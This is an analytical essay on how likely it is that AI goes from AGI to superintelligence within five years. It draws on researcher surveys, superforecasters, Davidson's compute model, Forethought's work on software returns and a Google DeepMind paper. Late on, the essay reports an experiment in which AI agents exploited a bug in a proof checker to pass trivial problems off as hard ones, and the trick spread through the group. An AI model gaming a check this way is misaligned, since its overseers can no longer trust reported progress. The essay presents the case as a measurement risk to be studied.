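The later surveys reached many more people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) contacted everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015 and received 352 responses (21%). AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) contacted authors from the same two conferences and received 738 responses (17%). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which expanded the list to six publication venues,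 offered $50 for taking part, and received 2,778 responses (15%). Each respondent saw only some of the questions, so each 2023 takeoff figure comes from just under 300 people.

These surveys kept the term "high-level machine intelligence" but made it harder to satisfy. Unaided machines must be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone uses them for it. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), each participant then answered one of three questions:

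- How likely is it that, within two years and within thirty years, there will be machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions"? The median answers were 10% and 60%. (In 2016 the thirty-year median was 50%.)
- How likely is it that machine intelligence will dramatically speed up global technological improvement, for example by a factor of ten, within the same two periods? The medians were 20% and 80% in all three surveys.
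- How likely is it that a stated argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct? The median answer was always "about even chance", meaning 41–60%.

Individual answers varied a lot. In 2016, the interquartile range was 1% to 25% for vastly better AI within two years and 5% to 50% for the technological speed-up.

Starting from a more advanced level of AI should have shortened the remaining distance and made the probabilities higher than in Müller and Bostrom's survey, but the two-year median was the same and the thirty-year median was lower. The most likely explanation is the change of sample, since machine learning conference authors resemble Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors more than they resemble people who attend AGI conferences.

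The question's threshold is also lower than it looks. The question explains "vastly better" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper", so AI that did every job at roughly human quality for a hundredth of the price would count. The cost of running AI at a given level of ability has been falling quickly for years, so a respondent who took the wording literally should probably have given more than 10% for two years. This suggests that most respondents took the question to be about capability.

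AI Impacts also ran a survey in 2024. In July 2025, Katja Grace, who leads this work, said in a reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) that the results "should be out soon". In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. The newest published answers to the takeoff questions therefore date from October 2023 and predate three years of rapid progress.

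### From two years and thirty to five

If each respondent's probabilities rise with time, the median for five years must fall between the medians for two and thirty. For the 2022 and 2023 surveys, that means anywhere from 10% to 60%. The two interpolation methods used for the Metaculus quartiles give narrower figures. Spreading the 50 percentage points in between evenly over the years gives

$$10 + 50 \times \frac{5-2}{30-2} \approx 15$$

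and spreading them evenly on a logarithmic scale gives

$$10 + 50 \times \frac{\ln(5/2)}{\ln(30/2)} \approx 27$$

A Weibull curve, often used to model waiting times, gives about 20% when drawn through the same two points. The table shows the results of the two simpler methods for all the surveys.

| Survey and event | 2 years | 30 years | 5 years, evenly over years | 5 years, evenly on a log scale |
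|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, superintelligence, medians | 10% | 75% | 17% | 32% |
| Müller and Bostrom, superintelligence, means | 19% | 62% | 24% | 34% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016, vastly better AI | 10% | 50% | 14% | 24% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 and 2023, vastly better AI | 10% | 60% | 15% | 27% |
| AI Impacts, all three surveys, tenfold technological speed-up | 20% | 80% | 26% | 40% |

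The means are the fairer comparison with Metaculus, whose blended forecast is also an average. Using them narrows the gap, but the surveys' 24% to 34% is still about half of Metaculus's 63%. The age of the surveys doesn't explain the rest, because in February 2022, a few months before the second AI Impacts survey, Metaculus users put the probability of a takeoff in under 60 months only a little below 75%. A more likely explanation is that Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and those who choose to forecast superintelligence probably take the idea more seriously than the average conference author.

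In the survey's version of the intelligence explosion argument, once AI systems do nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. In 2023, 29% of respondents thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about even odds, and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

The median of 41–60% is not the probability of a takeoff in under 60 months, because the five years start when AI does nearly all research and end with faster technological progress, which need not mean superintelligence. The argument is also only that the loop "could" have this effect. Still, the answers are reasonably consistent with those on the technological speed-up, where logarithmic interpolation gives 40% for five years. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant didn't expect an intelligence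 explosion but gave it a substantial probability.

### Two wordings, 69 years apart

The 2023 survey's two dates for full automation are a sign that answers depend on wording. One group of participants estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (2047), and another estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation (2116). An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two events should be close together.

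Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they point to some differences between the questions. Only the task question told participants to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Participants given the occupation question began by giving dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may make full automation seem more distant. Some participants may also have forecast adoption, although the definition excludes it.

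The 2116 date also conflicts with the takeoff answers. If human-level AI arrives in 2047 and the chance of AI vastly better than humans at all professions reaches 60% thirty years later, interpolation puts the 50% point at roughly 2065 to 2071. Every occupation should be automatable by then, about half a century before 2116. Different people answered each question, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. But respondents might well have predicted a slower takeoff if they had seen the list of occupations first.

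Another framing effect probably works in the opposite direction. Half of the participants gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of human-level AI, and their 50% point was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, and their 50% point was 34 years away. All the takeoff questions used this second format, with fixed periods of two and thirty years. If the format doubled the waiting times there too, the respondents' probability for ten years would apply to five, and the logarithmic estimate for 2023 would rise from 27% to about 40%. Nobody has tested whether the effect applies to the takeoff questions, and Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate.

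The statistical analysis also adds some uncertainty to the dates. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts have to fit a curve to each person's three answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. The takeoff medians avoid this problem because they are the middle answers.

### What happened to the dated milestones

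The surveys also asked when AI would be able to do particular tasks, and enough time has passed to check some of the answers. The largest errors are in mathematics. In 2016, respondents expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for university students, in about 34 years. In 2025, an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the equivalent contest for school students. In 2023, respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI solved one of those in 2026, 24 years early.

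Experts surveyed more recently did only somewhat better. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a recurring survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The forecast turned out to be right, but it put a lot of probability on dates after 2040 when the event was only a year or so away.

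Researchers have also been too optimistic. In 2016 they expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee within six years, but participants in 2023 still placed this in the future. The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the expected dates moved later for 15 of the 18 tasks that could be compared with 2016 and earlier for the other three.

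Researchers have tended to expect physical skills too soon and difficult reasoning too late. The second error matters more for takeoff speed, because an intelligence explosion depends on AI research, which is mostly reasoning and programming. In a 2016 survey, the median estimates for automating the job of an AI researcher were 80 years among people who had studied in Europe, 109 in Asia and 124 in North America. The survey's combined forecast for AI that could do every task better than humans was 45 years. Someone who expects AI research to be among the last jobs automated has little reason to expect a feedback loop soon after human-level AI, which may partly explain why the two-year figures were so low.

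The researchers underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hard intellectual work. Their timeline and takeoff estimates both depend on that rate, but the error doesn't directly show that the takeoff estimates were wrong. A person can misjudge when AI will reach human level and still be right about what happens next.

### Superforecasters did no better

If researchers lack forecasting skill, superforecasters might do better. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams for four months and explained their forecasts in writing. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the median date for "advanced AI" was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts. The criteria for advanced AI were stricter than Metaculus's criteria for weak AGI but looser than its criteria for strong AGI.

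That question is still open, so nobody can score the forecasts yet. But the superforecasters' 90% interval ran from 2035 to 2120, which leaves about 5% for any date before 2035. That looks far too low given what AI could do by late 2026. The experts' interval began in 2029.

Discussion during the tournament did not clearly improve the forecasts. The spread of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, but they converged on dates that now seem too late. The spread among the AI experts, of whom there were only nine, grew by 35%.

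The tournament's superforecasters and experts also gave inconsistent answers. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The same 78 people gave the same event a 3% chance of happening by 2100, but the chance can't be lower for the later deadline, which includes the earlier one. The experts were more inconsistent, giving 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. Neither group had an incentive to be accurate in this follow-up survey, so these were not their best forecasts.

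The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* allows a rough comparison of the two groups in later rounds of the institute's panel. Their forecasts are usually similar, but experts tend to predict more progress when the groups disagree. Since recent forecasts have mostly erred by predicting too little progress, this is a modest reason to prefer the experts on AI, whatever advantage superforecasters have in geopolitics.

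### How much weight the answers deserve

Grace and colleagues argue that AI researchers are among the people best placed to make an educated guess because they know the technology and have watched it develop. Averaging many noisy guesses can also give a fairly accurate result. The earlier paper on the 2016 survey adds that individual breakthroughs are hard to predict, but long-run progress in many technologies has been surprisingly regular, so people who know the trends can extrapolate from them.

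The samples also seem better than those of many surveys on this topic. The invitations revealed little about the subject, which made it harder for people to opt in because they had strong views on it. Only 7.6% of respondents in the journal version said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. A few enthusiasts or alarmists are therefore unlikely to account for the results.

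The same 7.6% is also a reason for doubt, because most respondents hadn't thought very hard about the timing of advanced AI and had presumably thought even less about what would follow it. They are experts in machine learning, but much of the takeoff question is about economics, hardware supply and how research productivity responds to more labour. Experts in other fields have often forecast poorly even within their own subject.

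Between 2016 and 2023, the forecast date for human-level AI moved from 2061 to 2047, but the two-year medians stayed at exactly 10% and 20%. Researchers may have a settled opinion about takeoff that doesn't depend on the date, or they may write 10% and 20% when they think something is possible but unlikely and have a few seconds to choose a number. The second explanation seems more plausible, because the medians stayed the same while what AI could do changed greatly, including with the arrival of ChatGPT.

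The surveys are therefore good evidence of researchers' opinions but rather weak evidence about takeoff speed. As of late 2023, most machine learning researchers didn't expect superintelligence within five years of human-level AI, but few ruled it out. The range of 15% to 30% probably underestimates the actual probability, given the question format and the record on mathematics, though neither is enough to determine by how much. A direct question about five years, asked in both formats, would remove the need to interpolate and show how much the format affects the answers.

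## Tom Davidson's models of takeoff speed

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates takeoff speed from quantities that people can at least partly measure, such as the price of computing, research spending and the efficiency of algorithms, whereas the researchers in those surveys gave probabilities without showing how they reached them. In the simulations, AI took a median of about three years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. Davidson's own probabilities imply roughly a 63% chance that this takes less than five years.

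Davidson expects the transition from AGI to superintelligence to take less than a year. The research organization Forethought later studied this transition in more detail, and its conclusions depend heavily on one number, the returns to software research (r).

### Effective compute and the gap to AGI

Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. The model multiplies this number by the quality of the algorithms to get *effective compute*. If a 2025 algorithm needs a tenth as many operations as a 2020 algorithm to produce equally good AI, each operation in 2025 counts as ten.

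Davidson assumes that some amount of computing, however large, would have been enough to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020. His median estimate of that amount is 10^36 operations, about 300 billion times the largest training run at the time. He treats every later idea in AI as reducing that amount. This approach makes the problem tractable, but it leaves out the possibility that AGI needs a wholly new method. The model also leaves out the supply of training data.

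The length of a takeoff then depends on a distance and a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times as much, or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but anything from one to eight orders of magnitude seems plausible. The evidence is thin and points in different directions:

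- OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had a training run about 300 times the size of GPT-2's. Two more improvements that large might cross the gap, which suggests about five orders of magnitude.
- In humans, a 10% larger brain goes with about 5 extra IQ points. Extrapolating "heroically", as the report puts it, a brain ten times larger would gain about 120 points, which seems like enough to cross the gap. Depending on how brain size translates into training, that suggests one or two orders of magnitude.
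- If AI can learn a fifth of all tasks from examples that take seconds, but needs examples lasting months to learn the rest, the gap is more than five orders of magnitude.
- The tasks within a job are hard to separate. An AI that could take over 20% of them without much reorganization might be nearly good enough to take over all of them, which suggests a smaller gap.

The brain comparison is probably the weakest of these, because it puts intelligence on a single scale. Computers are already far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, so they could automate a fifth of cognitive work long before the rest. As a precedent, Davidson suggests that people have automated over 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, with methods that fell far short of automating everything.

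### How eight years became three

The effective compute of the largest training run grows as algorithms improve, computing gets cheaper and spending rises. Davidson first estimates how fast these changes would happen if companies built ever better AI but used it only for demonstrations. He assumes that investors "wake up" when AI can automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. After that, the share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a ceiling, and total spending on AI chips doubles about every three years. Research budgets grow by about 17% a year for chips and 25% for software.

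Under these assumptions, effective compute grows about fivefold a year at first and about 2.5-fold a year once the share of chips stops rising. Crossing four orders of magnitude takes about eight years. A version of the model that includes more research and production bottlenecks raises this to about twelve years.

Letting AI help with the research brings it down to five. Suppose AI can do half the tasks involved in designing better algorithms. Human researchers can then concentrate on the other half, which at least doubles their output. Companies can also run far more AI workers than there are researchers, but the tasks that still need people hold back the total. In Davidson's simplified version, automating a share *x* of the tasks multiplies research output by at least

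$$\frac{1}{1-x}$$

and by at most the cube of that amount. (The exponent of three reflects a guess about how strongly the remaining human tasks hold back the rest.) With 20% of tasks automated, research speeds up by a factor of between 1.25 and 2. At 50%, the factor is between 2 and 8, and at 75% it is between 4 and 64. The help from AI is therefore modest at the start of the gap and very large near the end. AI also raises economic output, which leaves more money for chips.

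The remaining reduction, from five years to three, comes from uncertainty about the inputs. Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with randomly chosen values and threw out combinations that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. That ruled out many of the widest gaps and reduced the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude, which takes about four years to cross. Some runs also made AI research much easier to automate than other work, which brought the median down to about three years.

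The growth rates in this model now look low. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that the computing used in leading training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010 and that algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year, so effective compute was growing more than tenfold a year. At tenfold a year, it would grow by four orders of magnitude in four years without any help from AI, half as long as in the simple calculation. But much of this growth comes from spending, and companies can't keep multiplying their spending for many more years before a single training run costs an implausible share of world output. The faster rates are therefore a good reason to expect a shorter takeoff only if it starts while spending is still growing this quickly.

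### Davidson's probabilities at five years

Davidson added about ten percentage points to the simulation's probability of a takeoff in under a year, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump that the model can't represent. Davidson also lengthened takeoffs in general by about 30%, since companies need time to put AI to work in research, move people to other tasks and collect data. The table shows the resulting probabilities, which all assume that AGI arrives by 2100.

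| What the interval covers | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years | Under 5 years, interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in the whole economy | 25% | 50% | 80% | 63% |
| From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in AI research and development | 10% | 30% | 70% | 47% |
| Whole economy, if AGI needs about 10^31 operations instead of 10^36 | 40% | 70% | 90% | 78% |

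The last column uses the same logarithmic interpolation as for the Metaculus quartiles. For the first row, that is

$$50 + 30 \times \frac{\ln(5/3)}{\ln(10/3)} \approx 63$$

Davidson has also directly put the chance of a takeoff lasting more than five years at about 40%, so the interpolated figure is close. For AI research, his list of percentiles puts the median at exactly five years, which means a probability of 50% instead of 47%. The unadjusted simulations give about 67% for the whole economy and 56% for AI research.

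The takeoff is slower in AI research than in the whole economy because AI should automate AI research first, so the interval starts much earlier. By the time AI can automate 20% of tasks in the whole economy, it might already be able to automate 40% of tasks in AI research. Counting from 20% of AI research therefore includes a period when AI is still giving researchers little help. The two rows describe the same events, not two opinions about how fast AI will improve.

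The third row does represent a different view of the world. If AGI needs less compute, the gap must be narrower, because AI that automates 20% of tasks must still be better than current AI. Companies would also reach the start of the gap while still using a small share of the world's chips for their largest training runs. They could then cross much of the gap by buying or reallocating chips, without waiting for better ones.

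Progress since 2023 favours the third row over the first. If AGI needs 10^36 operations and the gap is four orders of magnitude, AI needs 10^32 to automate 20% of cognitive tasks. Growth of about tenfold a year since early 2023 would put the largest training runs of late 2026 at around 10^28, still 10,000 times too small. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, lists achievements such as generating hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch and porting a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks. It is hard to believe that systems like these still need 10,000 times more compute to automate a fifth of cognitive work. If AGI needs 10^31 operations and the gap is three orders of magnitude, they would be at about the 20% level now. Mathematics and programming are unusually easy to automate, so this evidence isn't conclusive,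 but 78% seems closer than 63% to what the model would imply today.

The Metaculus quartiles in mid-2026 also implied a 63% probability of going from weak AGI to superintelligence within five years. The match is a coincidence, because Davidson's interval runs from AI that could automate 20% of tasks to AGI. If weak AGI arrived at that 20% point, and superintelligence came a full year after AGI, Davidson's interval would have to take less than four years for superintelligence to arrive within five years of weak AGI. His probabilities would then imply about 57%, or more if weak AGI arrived later. Davidson's view implies a probability well above 63% for the step from AGI to superintelligence, which is the interval closest to a fast takeoff in the sense used here.

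### AI that improves AI on the same chips

In 2023, Davidson expected less than a year between AGI and superintelligence, for two main reasons. With human researchers alone, the efficiency of AI software was already doubling about once a year. And by the time anyone trains AGI, companies should have enough chips to run copies of it that increase research labour more than tenfold. The first doubling of efficiency after AGI would then take a month or less. AI would probably also have been speeding up chip design and production for some years by then.

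The pattern in the table has one exception. If AGI needed less than about 10^28 operations, progress towards it would be faster, but it could arrive before companies had the chips to run many copies of it. Research might then not speed up much, which could make progress after AGI slower.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Daniel Eth, examines what happens once AI can do all AI research and development. AI could improve a great deal without better chips, through better training methods, data and network designs, and better software around the models. A *software intelligence explosion* is an acceleration in AI progress that comes from these improvements alone. Many sceptics of an intelligence explosion point out that better chips take years to design and manufacture, but a software intelligence explosion would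 not require them.

Two forces compete. Better software lets the same chips run more or faster AI researchers, which speeds up research. But researchers make the easiest improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work. The outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. If *S* is efficiency and *R* is all the research done so far, then

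$$S \propto R^{\,r}$$

Doubling *S* requires multiplying *R* by $2^{1/r}$. At r = 0.5, for example, total research has to quadruple for each doubling of efficiency, so each doubling takes four times as much work as the one before it. Meanwhile, every doubling of efficiency also doubles the AI workforce that the chips can support, and that workforce gets through twice as much research in a month. The time for each doubling, compared with the previous one, is therefore

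$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}$$

When r = 1, the two forces cancel and every doubling takes the same amount of time. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. When r is above 1, each takes less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings fit in a finite time, which is a mathematical singularity.

Suppose the first doubling takes three months. At r = 0.5, later doublings take 6, 12 and 24 months, so four are complete after 45 months and the fifth would end in month 93. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, and nine fit into 60 months. At r = 1.2, each takes 11% less time, and the whole infinite series adds up to

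$$\frac{3}{1-2^{1/1.2-1}} \approx 27.5 \text{ months}$$

The table adds the result for a first doubling of one month, the longest that Davidson expected in 2023.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Within 60 months, if the first takes 3 months | Within 60 months, if the first takes 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 doublings (16-fold) | 5 doublings (32-fold) |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 9 doublings (about 500-fold) | 14 doublings (about 16,000-fold) |
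| 1 | the same | 20 doublings (about a million-fold) | 60 doublings |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | runs away before month 28 | runs away before month 10 |

Growth would not become infinite, because there is some limit to how much intelligence software can get out of a chip. The formula stops being useful well before the end of the series. Even at r = 1.2, if the first doubling takes three months, only about five doublings happen in the first year, so an observer might not notice anything explosive until the second year.

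The value r = 1, which people often treat as the line between a fast takeoff and a slow one, is too strict a threshold for a limit of 60 months. If r = 0.8 and the first doubling of efficiency takes one month, progress slows throughout, but efficiency still rises within 60 months by more than the four orders of magnitude that Davidson puts between 20% automation and AGI. If that is enough to get from AGI to superintelligence, the takeoff is fast without any singularity. If the first doubling takes three months, the same r gives a 500-fold gain, slightly more than the increase in training computation between GPT-2 and GPT-3. That would be a big improvement in AI, but it is much less clear that it would amount to superintelligence.

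The formula also assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the amount of research done. In practice, researchers duplicate one another's work, and some steps have to wait for others. Davidson's 2023 model includes a penalty for this, which is the third most important influence on takeoff speed in the model, after the compute needed for AGI and the width of the gap. The penalty would be smaller for AI researchers who think faster than for a larger number of researchers working at ordinary speed.

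### The evidence on r

The AI researchers in question don't exist yet, so estimates of r come from human research. If efficiency grows by a larger percentage each year than spending on software research, r is above 1. In 2023, Davidson estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending had produced about 1.25 doublings of efficiency, a deliberately cautious figure. Most measurements in particular fields found that the efficiency of algorithms doubled every one to two years, but he assumed 2.5 years for the algorithms that matter for AGI. With a doubling time of 1.25 years and the same growth in research, r would have been 2.5.

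Forethought repeated the comparison in 2025 with evidence from several areas of machine learning and computer science, using the number of human researchers to approximate research effort. Efficiency probably grew faster than the effort required, which again puts r above 1. If so, in the simple model, the first AI that fully automates AI research would lead to dramatically better AI within months.

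*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more skeptical. It reports that earlier estimates put substantial probability on values above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but it calls the data weak and the models misspecified. It argues that targeted experiments would do more to settle the question than further analysis of the same historical data.

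The criticism seems right, at least about how precise the estimates can be. The number of researchers is a rough measure of research effort. Companies also gave researchers far more computing power over the same years, so some of the gains the estimates credit to additional people probably came from additional experiments. If so, the estimates of r are too high for a fixed stock of chips. The difference between an r of 0.8 and an r of 1.2, which completely changes the outcome after five years, is small compared with the uncertainty about how quickly algorithms have been improving.

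*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), a follow-up from Forethought, simulates a software intelligence explosion while varying the initial speed-up, the distance to the limits of software, and r. It estimates about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, three years of progress is a 1,000-fold increase, or about ten doublings.

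These figures can't be converted directly into the probability of superintelligence within 60 months of AGI. Three years of progress might not be enough to reach superintelligence, and the forecast assumes full automation of AI research, which could come before or after AGI, depending on how AGI is defined. But many cases that miss the one-year mark would still count as fast within a 60-month window. If the first doubling takes one month, the first ten take about 25 months in total at r = 0.8 and 85 years at r = 0.5. Most of the chance of a slow takeoff on this route therefore comes from values of r well below 1, or from a slow start.

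The limits on software efficiency are even more speculative than r. In the discussion of the follow-up paper, one of its authors explained that the estimates came from interviewing people about how far AI might exceed the human brain's efficiency, then having others review the answers. The author accepted the criticism that the true uncertainty was much wider than in the simulations, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. A wider range would affect the size of an explosion more than the chance of one starting, but it would still raise the probability of reaching superintelligence, since a low ceiling on software efficiency could stop an explosion before that point.

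### Whether experiments hold everything up

The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that AI researchers have to test ideas by training models, and a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments at once. Training a new generation of AI can also take months, however quickly someone comes up with the design.

The result changes greatly if research depends equally on labour and experiments, so that doubling labour alone multiplies research output by only $\sqrt{2}$. Each doubling of efficiency then takes $2^{1/r - 1/2}$ times as long as the last, and progress accelerates only if r is above 2. At r = 1.2 with a first doubling of three months, each doubling takes 26% longer than the one before, and only seven are complete after 60 months.

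Forethought replies that better algorithms also make experiments more efficient. If a new method trains an equally capable model with half the computation, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of that kind, or finish each in half the time. In the derivation, both inputs to research then double, and the original formula applies again. Developers can also use part of each gain to shorten long training runs instead of training larger models. This argument has some historical support, since algorithmic improvements have already made both experiments and training runs more efficient.

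The disagreement then depends on the scale at which researchers have to test new ideas. If a small model reliably shows what will work in a large one, the reply is strong, because researchers can keep their experiments at a fixed level of capability while the cost falls. If they have to train frontier models to learn what they need, they will use every gain in efficiency to run bigger experiments, and the number of experiments will stay the same. Genewein and colleagues lean partly towards the second possibility. They write that even digital researchers running at superhuman speed would have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results, although purely digital experiments would delay them less than physical ones.

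The reply probably shows that a fixed stock of chips wouldn't stop progress. It doesn't establish that the compute needed per experiment would fall as fast as AI labour grew, and even a modest shortfall can make progress slow down instead of accelerating. In 2023 Davidson acknowledged that compute-intensive experiments or repeated training runs of several months might become a bottleneck, but he still expected superintelligence within a year of AGI. Unless r is also low, experiments seem more likely to stretch that year into several than to push the transition past 60 months. The stock of chips would also grow over those five years.

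### Google DeepMind on what could slow the step

Genewein and colleagues consider a larger gain in capability than Davidson does. They define AGI as a system that roughly matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. Their superintelligence must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and do so perhaps ten times faster. A forecaster using these definitions should give a lower probability of a takeoff within 60 months than one who starts counting from AI as good as human professionals.

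The paper doesn't give a probability of a fast takeoff within 60 months of AGI. The closest it comes is the statement that passing through AGI and into superintelligence within the next decade or two "cannot easily be dismissed" (quoted in Pethokoukis, 2026, *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*). Because that period includes the wait for AGI, the statement gives little indication of how long the step from AGI to superintelligence would take.

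The paper describes four routes that could operate together: more computing and data, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and AI that improves AI. Only the last is the feedback loop that r measures. Large groups of AI systems could produce a fast takeoff even if r is low. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls fourfold each year. At that rate, the cost would fall about 1,000-fold over 60 months, so a company that could afford to run 10,000 copies of the first AGI could run ten million for the same money five years later. The researchers find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than at first, would not amount to superintelligence.

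It is uncertain how well such a group would work together. Human organizations do well partly because their members specialize, whereas today's groups of AI systems gain mostly from working in parallel. Ten million copies with the same blind spots might not find something that a thousand different experts would. The calculation also assumes that costs keep falling at the current rate for five years after AGI, which seems reasonable if AI is helping with the research.

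Research itself may get harder. Keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. But Genewein and colleagues note that a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers within hours by reassigning chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. They think the need for more researchers may therefore be only a minor friction for the thinking part of research. That seems right for a single 18-fold increase, but the difficulty keeps growing, so the outcome depends on r rather than on how quickly a company can add workers once.

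A more basic obstacle is the paper's *abstraction barrier*. Today's models learn mainly from concepts that humans have already put into words. According to the paper, a model trained on as much data as today's, all of it from before Newton, would be highly unlikely to work its way to general relativity. If superintelligence has to form new concepts and test them against the physical world, it will have to wait for chemical reactions, biological growth and other processes that better software doesn't speed up, so progress would follow the pace of experimental science.

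The thought experiment is less convincing than it looks, because no human of that time could have reached general relativity alone either. It took many people more than two centuries of observation and mathematics. A fairer test would let a large group of AI systems build on one another's results and request new measurements. They would still need those measurements, which could add years in fields where experiments are slow. Most AI research doesn't depend on such slow experiments, so the delay would affect when AI meets some definitions of superintelligence more than it would affect the feedback loop.

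AI systems that improve AI also need a reliable way to tell whether a change is an improvement, which gets harder once no human can judge the results. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the others.

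A group like this would record rapid progress while achieving nothing. If the same thing happened in AI research, a company's internal measurements could show a high r when the true r was much lower. This may be the most serious technical obstacle on the list, because more computing power makes it worse by allowing a stronger search, which finds more flaws in the test. Using AI to check other AI could help, as the objecting agents suggest, but the paper treats evaluating general intelligence above the human level as an unsolved problem.

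Other obstacles have more obvious remedies. High-quality human text may run out later this decade, but AI can generate more training data by running simulations and practicing on tasks with checkable answers. Chips, electricity and investment may not keep growing at current rates, but large revenues from AI would help fund further growth, and better algorithms reduce how much is needed. These constraints matter most if superintelligence requires larger training runs and least if software improvements alone can produce it.

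Genewein and colleagues think accidents, misuse or a public backlash could also lead governments to cap the rate of AI progress, though economic and military competition might override such limits. Davidson's estimates allow for ordinary testing and gradual release, but not for an unusually large effort to delay AI out of concern about catastrophe. The estimate of less than a year from AGI to superintelligence assumes that nobody deliberately slows progress. These probabilities should be lower for anyone who expects governments to restrain AGI for several years.

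## The AI Futures Project's forecasts and the evidence of November 2026

Davidson's models start from research spending and the efficiency of algorithms, while the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, extrapolates from what current AI systems can do. The group is best known for AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. When it came out, the scenario was already faster than its authors' median forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median for the intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028 during the project, and other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The post recommends treating the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome.

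In December 2025 the group released the AI Futures Model, which simulates the same process many times under different assumptions. Eli Lifland, a co-author, gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow within three years of the full automation of coding, so his probability for five years must be higher. In November 2026, a study of the AI company Anthropic led the group to move its forecast dates sharply earlier. The study is much weaker evidence about how long a takeoff would last than about those dates.

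### Four milestones and one scarce skill

The model follows AI through a series of milestones, of which four matter most here:

- An *automated coder* can replace a leading AI company's entire programming staff.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* also matches the best human researcher at deciding what to investigate, so it can do all AI research and development.
- A *top-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group uses this as its definition of AGI.
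- A *superintelligence* is better than the best humans at virtually all such tasks, by twice the margin that separates the best humans from the median professional.

The original model estimates when the automated coder will arrive using measurements by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of a task by how long skilled people need to do it, and an AI system's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds on half its attempts. The forecasters guess what time horizon an automated coder would need and convert it into an amount of effective compute. The model then simulates how quickly a company reaches that amount, given its chips, its human researchers and the help it receives from AI.

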